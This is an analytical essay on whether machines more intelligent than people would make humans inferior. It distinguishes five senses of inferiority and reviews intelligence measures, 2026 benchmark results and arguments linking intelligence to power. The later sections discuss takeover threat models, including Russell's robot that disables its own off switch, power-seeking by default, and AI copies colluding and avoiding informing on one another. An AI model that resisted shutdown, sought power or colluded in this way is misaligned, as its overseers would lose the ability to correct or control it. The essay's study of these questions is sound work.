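# Would Machines More Intelligent Than People Make Humans Inferior?

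## The claim and the five senses of inferiority

The claim that machines will one day make human beings inferior dates back at least to 13 June 1863, when The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines*. In it, Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who later became a novelist, wrote of people and machines, "In the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race." Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have since taken up versions of the claim, but they mean different things by it. Some mean that machines will think better than people. Others worry about wages, about who will govern, or about whether a human life would still matter as much.

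According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, Butler got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he reached New Zealand, and published an anonymous dialogue about it in the same newspaper in late 1862. His 1863 letter, signed "Cellarius", applies the theory to machines. It argues that machines descend from the lever much as animals descend from simpler ancestors, and that they are selected for their usefulness to people, which changes them far faster than natural selection changes living things. Inventors were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to become for machines what intellect had been for humans.

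Butler wrote that people would fall behind machines in power and in "that moral quality of self-control". Machines would feel no jealousy, greed or regret, and people would look up to them as models of conduct. Humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler thought machines would have reason to treat people kindly, as people on the whole treat their animals, because the machines would depend on humans for fuel, repairs and, above all, reproduction. He thought a domesticated humanity would probably be better off than humanity in its "present wild state".

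Butler saw a weakness in this argument. It assumes that machines will treat people kindly because they need human help, but he conceded that machines might in time become able to reproduce, since people had every interest in building them that way. He then changed his tone and called for the destruction of every machine. If anyone thought this impossible, he added, that only proved that the servitude had already begun. It is hard to say how much of this he meant.

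In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950), the British mathematician who helped found computer science, considered objections to the idea that a machine could think. One, which he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, was that the consequences would be dreadful, so we should hope that it cannot happen. He wrote that few people put it so openly, but that it affects most who consider the matter. In his view, people like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would most like to prove them "necessarily superior", because then humans could never lose their "commanding position". Turing expected this feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking highly and base human superiority on it. He thought the objection called for consolation rather than refutation, and suggested looking for consolation in the transmigration of souls.

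That diagnoses a motive but leaves open whether the people who have it are mistaken. It also shows that they assume superior thinking is what keeps humans in command. Turing assumed this too. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore" people should expect the machines to take control, as in *Erewhon*, Butler's 1872 novel, which incorporates the ideas from his letter. Turing drew this conclusion without explaining how a clever machine would come to control anything.

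Turing (1951) was more careful in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a radio talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May of that year. He asked listeners to suppose that people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments. Even so, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". In this version, people are less clever than the machines and have lost rank in their own eyes, but they are still in control.

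### AGI and superintelligence

Turing had no settled name for the machines he described. Writers today mostly use two. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system able to do all, or nearly all, the work that people can do; economists often define it as the ability to perform all valuable work with computing resources. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), and Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. *Superintelligence* is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every cognitive domain. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) instead uses the word "savant" for a system that far exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, a definition that would include a pocket calculator.

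Researchers define human-level AI differently, and the differences matter for any claim about inferiority. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as a system that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They distinguish this human-level AI from "economy-level AI", so a system could meet their definition without having the specialised know-how that employers pay for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several competing definitions. One of them, "high-level machine intelligence", refers to systems that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person, which is much closer to a claim about jobs.

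Definitions of superintelligence can be very demanding. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly from the AI company Google DeepMind, describe a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They also consider a stricter definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves its performance. They decide against using it, partly because they find the label misleading. They argue that even if people could add no thinking of their own, people would still be needed to direct such a system towards results they find worthwhile. This is a fair point, but it assumes that people would still be giving the directions. Whether they would is a question about control, which no measure of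 performance can settle.

### Inferior in what respect?

Calling someone inferior is incomplete until we say to whom or what, and in what respect. Turing designed his test of machine thinking so as not to "penalise a man for losing in a race against an aeroplane". The man is slower than the aeroplane, but nobody concludes that he ranks below it or that it ought to govern him.

Writing about AI often doesn't specify in what respect people would be inferior. *Human Indignity* (2018), a paper on the legal personhood of AI, warns that if AI systems become more intelligent than people, humanity will find itself "relegated to an inferior place in the world". It then describes a rapid decline in which machines outcompete people at work, companies run by AI fire their staff, living conditions worsen, people lose rights, and human votes cease to matter. Each step needs its own argument. The step about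 votes, for example, depends on somebody first giving civil rights to software that can copy itself without limit, and the software's intelligence, however great, doesn't make that happen. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 petition with more than 71,000 signatures, calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. Its preamble lists similar fears, from "human economic obsolescence" to the loss of freedom, dignity and control.

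Five senses of the word cover most of what these writers have in mind.

A person is *cognitively inferior* to a machine when the machine outperforms them in thinking, learning or problem-solving. The test is to give both the same tasks and compare the results. These can vary by task, so a person may be inferior to a machine at chess but superior at comforting a friend.

*Economic inferiority* means earning or owning so little, compared with machines or their owners, that one's work or wealth hardly matters to production. The test is to imagine that the people in question stop working and withdraw their savings, and ask how far output would fall. One person's withdrawal would almost never reduce output noticeably, so the test makes sense only for large groups, such as everyone who lives on wages. It covers wealth as well as work because people, unlike the draught horses that engines replaced,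 can own things. A group whose labour had become worthless could still own the factories.

*Political subordination* is being subject to decisions that one cannot make, contest or reverse. One can test for it by picking a decision that somebody objects to and looking for a procedure by which that person could stop it, appeal against it or undo it later. The test shouldn't be applied too strictly, since no single voter can repeal a tax. Wilson (2024), in a review of *The Pecking Order*, explains how the political philosopher Niko Kolodny deals with this difficulty. Kolodny holds that people have a claim against being subordinate to others in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard. Officials have more power than citizens, but he finds this inequality less objectionable if all citizens have an equal opportunity to influence the body that controls the officials. He also thinks inequalities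 of power matter less when they are brief, escapable or limited to a narrow range of matters.

*Status inferiority* concerns regard, the last item in Kolodny's hierarchy. A person has it when others, or the person themselves, regard them as ranking lower. The evidence is in attitudes and manners: who gets respect and courtesy, whose interests others are willing to serve, and what people say about themselves when asked. A group can have low status without being worse at anything. The humbling in Turing's radio talk is of this kind, and it happens in human minds regardless of what, if anything, the machines think of people.

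The moral sense is the hardest to test. *Moral status* is the degree to which a being's interests or claims count for its own sake, and a being is *morally inferior* to another if it has less of it. Suppose two beings face the same harm and a rescuer can spare only one. If it would be right to favour one because of the kind of being it is, the other has lower moral status. A survey can't settle this, because a whole society may be wrong to rank a group low. Butler's "moral quality of self-control" concerns character rather than moral status, since a hot-tempered patient has the same claim on a surgeon as a calm one. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) asks whether an AI system capable of a trillion times more pleasure than any human would deserve more consideration than a human, or whether moral status is a threshold that people have already crossed,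 and all beings above it are equals.

### Three cases in which the senses come apart

A ten-year-old who inherits a fortune is worse than her trustees at nearly every intellectual task. She does no work, but she owns more than they ever will and the income is hers, so in the economic sense she is far above them. She cannot overrule their decisions about the money, so for now she is under their authority, although a court can remove them and she will be an adult in a few years. Nobody thinks her life counts for less than theirs.

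A ruler with cleverer officials is in nearly the opposite position. The treasurer understands money better than the ruler does, and the general understands war better, but the ruler signs the decrees and can dismiss them both. The ruler is cognitively inferior to them but politically superior, and usually has higher status too. This holds only while the ruler can refuse their advice and enforce the refusal, because a ruler who signs whatever they submit keeps little more than the title.

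Butler's dog shows that a creature can live well and still rank low. A well-kept dog eats regularly, sees a vet and has the affection of the household. It makes no economic contribution but is fed anyway. Its owner may nevertheless sell it, sterilise it or have it put down, and it cannot contest any of this. Most people would also say that its interests matter, but less than a person's. Butler's prediction that people would be better off under machines therefore does not answer the objection that people would be subordinate to them. Philosophers disagree about how much force that objection would keep if the machines ruled kindly.

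These cases show that inferiority in one sense does not logically entail inferiority in the others. The different kinds of inferiority could still occur together in practice, because each arrangement depends on something outside the comparison: courts enforce the child's title to her money, officials and soldiers obey the ruler's signature, and the dog has only its owner's goodwill. Anyone who argues that cleverer machines would leave people poor or powerless has to explain how the machines, or the people who run them, would weaken such supports.

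### Inferior to machines, or to their owners

Two years after his letter, Butler replied to it in the same newspaper. *Lucubratio Ebria* (1865), which he presented as the product of late-night whisky, rejects the view of "a previous correspondent" who had treated machines as living things destined to triumph over mankind. Butler now argued that machines are extra limbs. A watch, an umbrella or a railway train extends its user's body, and how many such limbs a person has depends on money. He concluded that the great division within the human race is between rich and poor. A rich man in New Zealand, unlike a poor one, can go to England whenever he likes. Butler proposed to measure the rich by the horsepower they could pay to set in motion, and remarked that others look on them with the sort of reverence "which a dog feels for man". He had made a similar comparison in 1863, but with machines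 rather than their owners in the master's place.

The same reckoning applies easily to *compute*, the computing resources used to run AI systems. Someone who can pay to run a million capable AI workers would have roughly the advantage over someone who can run none that Butler's man of a thousand horsepower had over his neighbour. Whether a person would be inferior to the machine or to its owner depends on the sense of inferiority. A person would be cognitively inferior to the machine, since owning a clever system does not make the owner clever. Economically, a person would mostly be inferior to owners, because software cannot currently own anything and the income from its work goes to somebody. A person could be politically subordinate to either, depending on whether a human is still responsible for the decisions and can change them. In the moral sense, a person could be inferior only to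 the machine, because owners have the same moral status as everyone else. Butler made a similar reservation about his rich man, whom he called "more highly organised" than the poor one but declined to call better.

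## What it means for a machine to be more intelligent than people

A person and a machine are easy to compare at one task, such as chess. To judge which is more intelligent in general, one has to combine results from many tasks, and the answer can depend on how they are combined. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a method that gives any person, animal or machine a single score.

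### One score for everyone

Legg and Hutter reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and thought that most of them amounted to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will come up heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time. If they are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess, so the score depends on learning as well as knowledge.

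They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The environment's weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit halves it. The agent's score, $\Upsilon$, is the sum of the weighted rewards over all environments in $E$.

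The weights largely determine which agent scores higher. If one environment needs a program 20 bits longer than another, its weight is smaller by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million. Even if a person collects the whole reward in the more complicated environment and a machine collects nothing there, the machine has the higher combined score if it beats the person by more than about a millionth of a point in the simpler one. Complicated environments do carry some weight together, because long programs far outnumber short ones, but an agent would have to lead in a great many of them to make up for a small deficit in a simple one.

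Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests also reward it. The correct continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection matters for any comparison between people and machines, because the situations in which people most need intelligence are not necessarily the simple ones.

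Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. The measure gives little weight to chess because describing it takes a fairly long program, and Deep Blue would do poorly at almost anything else. Even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards ranks above it. Legg and Hutter were much less sure where people would rank. A person should be able to work out how a very simple environment behaves, but much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and they thought it possible that people would not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms.

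Nobody can find out by calculating the scores, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that this makes it hard to build a practical test. $K$ also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions, so the formula gives definite scores only once someone has chosen a language. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to $K$, and that this number is small for reasonable choices. But $K$ is in an exponent, so a shift of only ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand, which could reverse a close ranking.

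### Faster, more numerous or better

The score also doesn't depend on how fast an agent chooses. The agent and its environment take turns, so two agents that make the same choices get the same score even if one needs a second for each choice and the other a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), treated such a difference in speed as one of three forms of superintelligence.

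A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom imagined a simulated brain that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological one and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Its speed would help much less with tasks that involve waiting for outside events, such as the end of a vaccine trial. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. It does best on problems that split easily into parts. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom explained this last idea by comparing humans with other animals, such as chimpanzees, which would not work out algebra by thinking for longer or in larger groups.

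Bostrom argued that a speed, collective or quality superintelligence could in time build the other two kinds, so which came first might not matter much in the long run. In the meantime, it could matter a good deal to the people living with it. With enough time and staff, people could in principle check the work of a mind that was merely fast, or of a large team of ordinary minds, but they might never understand some of the steps in a quality superintelligence's work, however long they studied them.

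### Ability as a profile

Psychologists disagree about whether the idea of overall intelligence makes sense even for people, and Legg and Hutter review the dispute. Louis Thurstone listed seven primary mental abilities, including word fluency, spatial visualisation and reasoning. Howard Gardner later argued that people have several separate intelligences, such as musical and interpersonal intelligence. Charles Spearman took the opposite view, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He called what the tests have in common *g*, for general intelligence.

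Spearman's correlation holds among people, which justifies ranking them roughly, but it need not hold between people and machines, and recent evidence suggests that it does not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared human raters with 18 AI models on short, everyday questions in 19 categories. The categories that people found harder tended to be easier for the models, with a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a complete reversal. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. The researchers chose only questions that at least one model had failed, and people and models answered partly different sets, so only the order of the categories is comparable, not the scores.

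When a machine is better at some abilities and a person is better at others, which one is more intelligent overall depends on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose a machine scores 98 at deduction and 80 at counting, and a person scores 70 at deduction and 95 at counting. The machine is ahead overall only if deduction makes up more than about 35% of the total. Legg and Hutter concede that weighting is a fundamental problem. They note that cultures value different abilities, which makes a truly objective comparison difficult and perhaps impossible.

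If a machine led in every cognitive domain, it would rank first however the domains were weighted, so the argument about weights would not apply. This is a good reason to define superintelligence, as most writers do, by a lead in nearly every cognitive domain. For a machine that leads in fewer domains, "smarter than people" is an incomplete description unless it specifies which ones.

### Where machines stood in late 2026

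*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), published in January 2025, introduced a test of expert knowledge and reasoning in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the final 2,500 questions, and the best model scored 8% on the full set. The first scores were low partly by design. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected those that a model could answer. But less than two years later, in November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with the help of tools.

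Probably no one person could score 74% on that exam, since someone who can answer the chemistry questions couldn't answer most of the others. But the contributors together knew all the answers. A machine with that score therefore does far better than an individual would, but worse than the group that wrote the exam.

Kelly and colleagues built *Humanity's First Exam* from the opposite kind of question, easy for people and embarrassing for a machine to get wrong. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers then counted a family as solved only if a model got all four variants right on each of four tries. By that standard, the five models solved an average of 86% of the families,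 and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 92.4%.

If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time. The models did much better because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions, or miscounts. More time to reason hardly helped with these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its consistent success rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 on vision.

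People make mistakes on such questions too. Human raters, with only pen and paper, got 90.8% of the original questions right, and this figure overstates their accuracy because the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three of the four raters solved. On a single try, the best models did better than people at a test made of questions that earlier models had got wrong. It is unknown whether the models are also more consistent than people, because each rater answered a question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

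In mathematics, AI has reached results that no one had found before. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In November, OpenAI released a proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the number to be close to n^2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

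The most famous of these theorems is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the proof as a library of roughly 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the result the day after the announcement.

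It is unclear which of Bostrom's forms of superiority this proof displays. It may contain ideas that no human would have had, or it may consist largely of ordinary steps, but more of them than any human could manage. The second would be a matter of speed and stamina. Nobody can easily tell, because there is no readable version. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). By contrast, Quanta Magazine reports in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that human experts have already unpacked the AI proof of a weaker statement, a proof that people had not managed to find themselves.

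Everyday technical work looks less one-sided. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, October 2026) lists as a main finding that AI research had not significantly accelerated end to end. Parts of the work were becoming automatic, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

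This may be changing quickly. By late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That is consistent with the 88%, since a tool can speed up work that people still direct. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Google DeepMind's figure is a share of code changes and Anthropic's is a share of research work, so the two don't show which lab depends more on its staff.

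### Compared with whom?

The raters in the study by Kelly and colleagues had no calculator and no search engine. People and machines are usually compared this way, and it is the right way to test the claim that people are cognitively inferior, because that claim is about what a human mind can do by itself. The evidence now supports the claim for many tasks. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that has tested more than 30 leading systems, finds in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that AI competes with or surpasses human experts in a growing number of domains. But the evidence does not support the claim for every task, as machines' trouble with pictures shows.

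At work, though, people can use the machine. Suppose an AI system drafts contracts faster and more accurately than any lawyer, but a lawyer who reads the draft spots a clause that this particular client would never accept. The lawyer would lose to the machine in a direct contest, but the two together do better than the machine alone. This can remain true however much the machine improves, as long as the person notices something it misses and mostly leaves the rest alone, because repeatedly overruling the machine where its judgment is better makes the result worse.

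In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argued that AI will greatly amplify what people can do, and that people should therefore develop the skills that complement it. He called the result human/AI "co-superintelligence". He said that someone who expects AI to replace people within a few years would instead try to build wealth before their skills become irrelevant. Which view is right depends on whether people continue to add something to what AI can do alone.

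The research organisation Epoch AI has tried to measure how much AI adds to a programmer's output. It took 7,524 changes that about 500 accounts made to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work estimated to take the unaided engineer more than 24 hours. Nobody timed an engineer doing the same work to check these estimates, and they don't show what the AI would have produced without a contributor. They do suggest that programmers without AI are falling behind programmers with it, which is an inequality between people.

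Claims about economic inferiority need the comparison that Epoch AI left out, between machines working alone and machines working with people. If adding people no longer improved the result, their work would hardly matter to production. Genewein and colleagues called this threshold human obsolescence, and the 88% figure is evidence that Google DeepMind had not reached it in October 2026, at least in programming. The figure doesn't show how many people the lab needed, since one engineer might steer machines that write as much code as ten engineers used to. It also doesn't show what those people would earn, which depends on prices and on who else could steer the machines.

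Political claims, such as the claim that machines could outwit a government or a court system, need a stricter comparison. These institutions have many people, records, procedures and money, and they can buy AI systems of their own. Evidence for the claim would have to show that the machines outperform the whole organisation, including its AI systems. The demanding definition of superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues comes closer to this than any exam does, because it compares the machine with tens of thousands of coordinated experts, although those experts have only the technology of 2010.

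The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the closest example of such a case, because the entire mathematical profession had failed to prove it for 167 years. But the proof was partly human work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news's summary of Alpöge's own account, he directed the search, starting with an easier case and then moving to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The task was also to prove a single theorem, and a program could check the answer. Few questions in government are like that, and political opponents can change their plans in response.

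## Whether greater intelligence brings power over others

A machine that could outwit a whole government would still need some way to turn its intelligence into control. Turing expected machines to take control but never said how. The best-known attempt to connect intelligence with control is the gorilla problem, which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes Russell as saying that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He does not want people to end up in the same position with superintelligent machines.

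Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. Humans control the gorillas' future because humans are more intelligent.
2. The relation is general: a much more intelligent group controls the future of a less intelligent one.
3. Machines will exceed humans in intelligence by a comparable margin.
4. So the human future will depend on machines.

Russell's conclusion in *If We Succeed* (2022) is more cautious than the fourth line. He concludes that people will face the problem of keeping power over entities far more powerful than themselves, and he thinks better design could solve it. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. Gorillas have little power in this sense, because they keep their forest only as long as people leave the trees standing.

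### What put humans in charge

Writers on AI often take the first premise for granted. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, asserts in passing that intelligence "bestowed us dominion over the planet". There are good reasons to believe the premise. Gorillas are much stronger than people, so strength does not explain human dominance. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts that intelligence helps a species in the very long run, but grants that people have used it to settle deserts, tundra and remote islands, all quite unlike the savannah where they evolved.

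Humans gained most of their power long after they evolved, though. By Klotz's figures, *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and perhaps a few hundred thousand people were alive 70,000 years ago. The species therefore had little power for about three-quarters of its existence. The population has since grown to more than eight billion without a comparable improvement in people's brains. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, point out that modern humans differ little from ancestral humans in biology, but have different knowledge and tools.

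People inherit most of this. A farmer uses seeds, a plough and a calendar that she could never have invented alone, and she trades with strangers for nearly everything else. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that one human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Intelligence still matters, because techniques accumulate only among creatures that can explain, copy and improve them. Gorillas have had as much time as humans but have not developed tools like the plough. The first premise is therefore about half right. Human minds made a cumulative culture possible, but humans also needed that culture, cooperation and large numbers to gain control over gorillas.

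If so, a single brilliant machine with no money, equipment or allies would be much like the person alone in the forest. But it would not need 200,000 years to build a culture, because developers train AI systems on human culture. Russell expects general-purpose AI to have access to all human knowledge and skills. People also have an advantage that gorillas never had, because they can use AI, including to monitor other AI, while a gorilla can't drive a bulldozer. Narayanan and Kapoor even deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have its help.

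### Why the cleverest people seldom rule

The second premise has an easy counterexample. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, as Carlsmith observes, but they have never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other animals is also limited. City governments have every technical advantage over rats but have not eliminated them.

Among people, intelligence brings advantages. Klotz cites research in which cognitive ability is among the strongest predictors of income and occupational status. Yet the cleverest people seldom rule. Power over a country depends on the support of others, such as voters, soldiers or party officials, and people rarely support someone for reasoning well. Many very clever people would also rather do something else. And however clever someone is, they have only one body and 24 hours in a day, and everyone else can combine against them.

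People also routinely direct others who know more than they do. A patient cannot check a surgeon's reasoning, but she can refuse the operation, ask another surgeon, and sue if it goes badly. A company's directors may understand the business much less than the chief executive does, but they set the executive's pay, read the auditors' report and can vote to dismiss the executive. Few voters could do the finance minister's job, but the electorate can vote out the government, and the opposition has a strong incentive to tell voters what has gone wrong.

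These people can control the expert without understanding the expert's methods. To do so, they must be able to judge the results, or find an independent expert who can, and they must be able to do without this particular expert. They also need courts and officials who will enforce their decision. They lose control when these conditions fail. For example, a patient gains little from a second opinion if every surgeon in town belongs to the same practice, and cannot refuse anything while under anaesthetic.

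These examples show that greater intelligence is not enough by itself to put one party in charge of another. But people differ from one another in intelligence far less than humans differ from gorillas, so the examples don't show that people could direct a superintelligence in the same way.

### A comparable margin

Nobody can say whether machines will exceed humans by as much as humans exceed gorillas, since there is no agreed scale for either gap. Russell himself thinks a single scale of intelligence is useless for AI, but he denies that this makes people safe. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he says that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, yet this has not helped them. A machine could likewise be worse than people at something and still have the abilities that matter for control.

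Carlsmith gives physical reasons to expect a large gap between machine and human intelligence. Neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, whereas a modern chip can run at about two billion cycles a second. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These figures compare hardware rather than thinking, but they give no reason to suppose human ability is near a ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that relatively few real-world cognitive tasks would be like chess, where AI has left people far behind. Mathematics has since begun to look like one of the few.

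If AI systems worked much faster than people, the usual ways of directing experts would work less well. Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, asks readers to imagine a company that runs fifty times faster than its chief executive, so that a year at the company passes in about a week of the executive's life. The executive could still hire, dismiss and give orders, but by the time an order went out, the situation that prompted it would be long past. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), Aguirre expects AI systems to absorb power as they become more autonomous, rather than give it to their owners as tools do.

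Copying matters at least as much, because it removes the disadvantage of being outnumbered. Anyone with a model's files and enough compute can run a thousand copies of it. Copies might also act together more easily than people do. Human conspirators have separate interests, and any one of them may gain by informing on the others. Copies with the same aims would have less reason to inform, though they may not share aims, since copies with different tasks and information can come into conflict. Even without a conspiracy, a second opinion from another copy is less useful than an independent one, because it is likely to repeat the same mistakes.

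Large teams of AI agents already exist. In May 2026, Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan called the single-prompt claim misleading because the prompt was many thousands of lines long. With three co-authors, they still accepted that the experiment adds to the evidence that teams of agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

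### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. In their account, more capable AI could lead to disaster in two steps. Capability may give a system power, and that power may then lead to a loss of human control. Those who fear superintelligence tend to have little hope of blocking the first step, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous power.

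Narayanan and Kapoor draw their methods largely from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of "least privilege", a system gets only the access its task requires, so an AI that prepares a firm's payments could not send them. Auditors test systems before and during use. Circuit breakers halt a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would either approve actions without checking them or make the firm too slow to compete with less careful rivals.

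Power can also come without much intelligence. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points to AI systems that already screen job applicants and decide on loans, and treats them as centres of power in their own right because of their position in society. A program that turns down a loan application may be far less intelligent than the applicant. But its output affects the applicant only because the bank acts on it, and the bank could stop doing so at any time. For now, the power seems to belong more to the bank than to the program.

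People do not usually lose power by owning software that is better than they are. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* lists this as a key counterargument, and says it seems to hold even when the software makes many decisions in carrying out its owner's wishes. This experience is reassuring about accounting programs and route planners, but less informative about systems that make long plans of their own, because such systems have hardly existed until now.

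### Whether machines would want power

Humans evolved among rivals, and some enjoy giving orders, but machines have no such history. The psychologist Steven Pinker has complained that stories of AI tyranny project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, sees no reason why machines should have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell quotes them both and agrees that a machine need not have such instincts, but argues that it would not need them to protect itself or seek power. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he gives the example of a robot told only to fetch coffee. It cannot do so if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. Money, information and computing power are likewise useful for almost any goal.

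In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes this idea precise for agents that choose whatever has the best expected result by their own standards. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a larger set of outcomes, including gambles between them. Suppose one door leads to a choice of tea or coffee, and another to a choice of tea, coffee or cocoa. Whatever the agent's tastes, it never does worse behind the second door. If each drink is equally likely to be its favourite, it does better there one time in three, when it likes cocoa best. An observer who doesn't know the agent's tastes can therefore predict that it won't prefer the first door.

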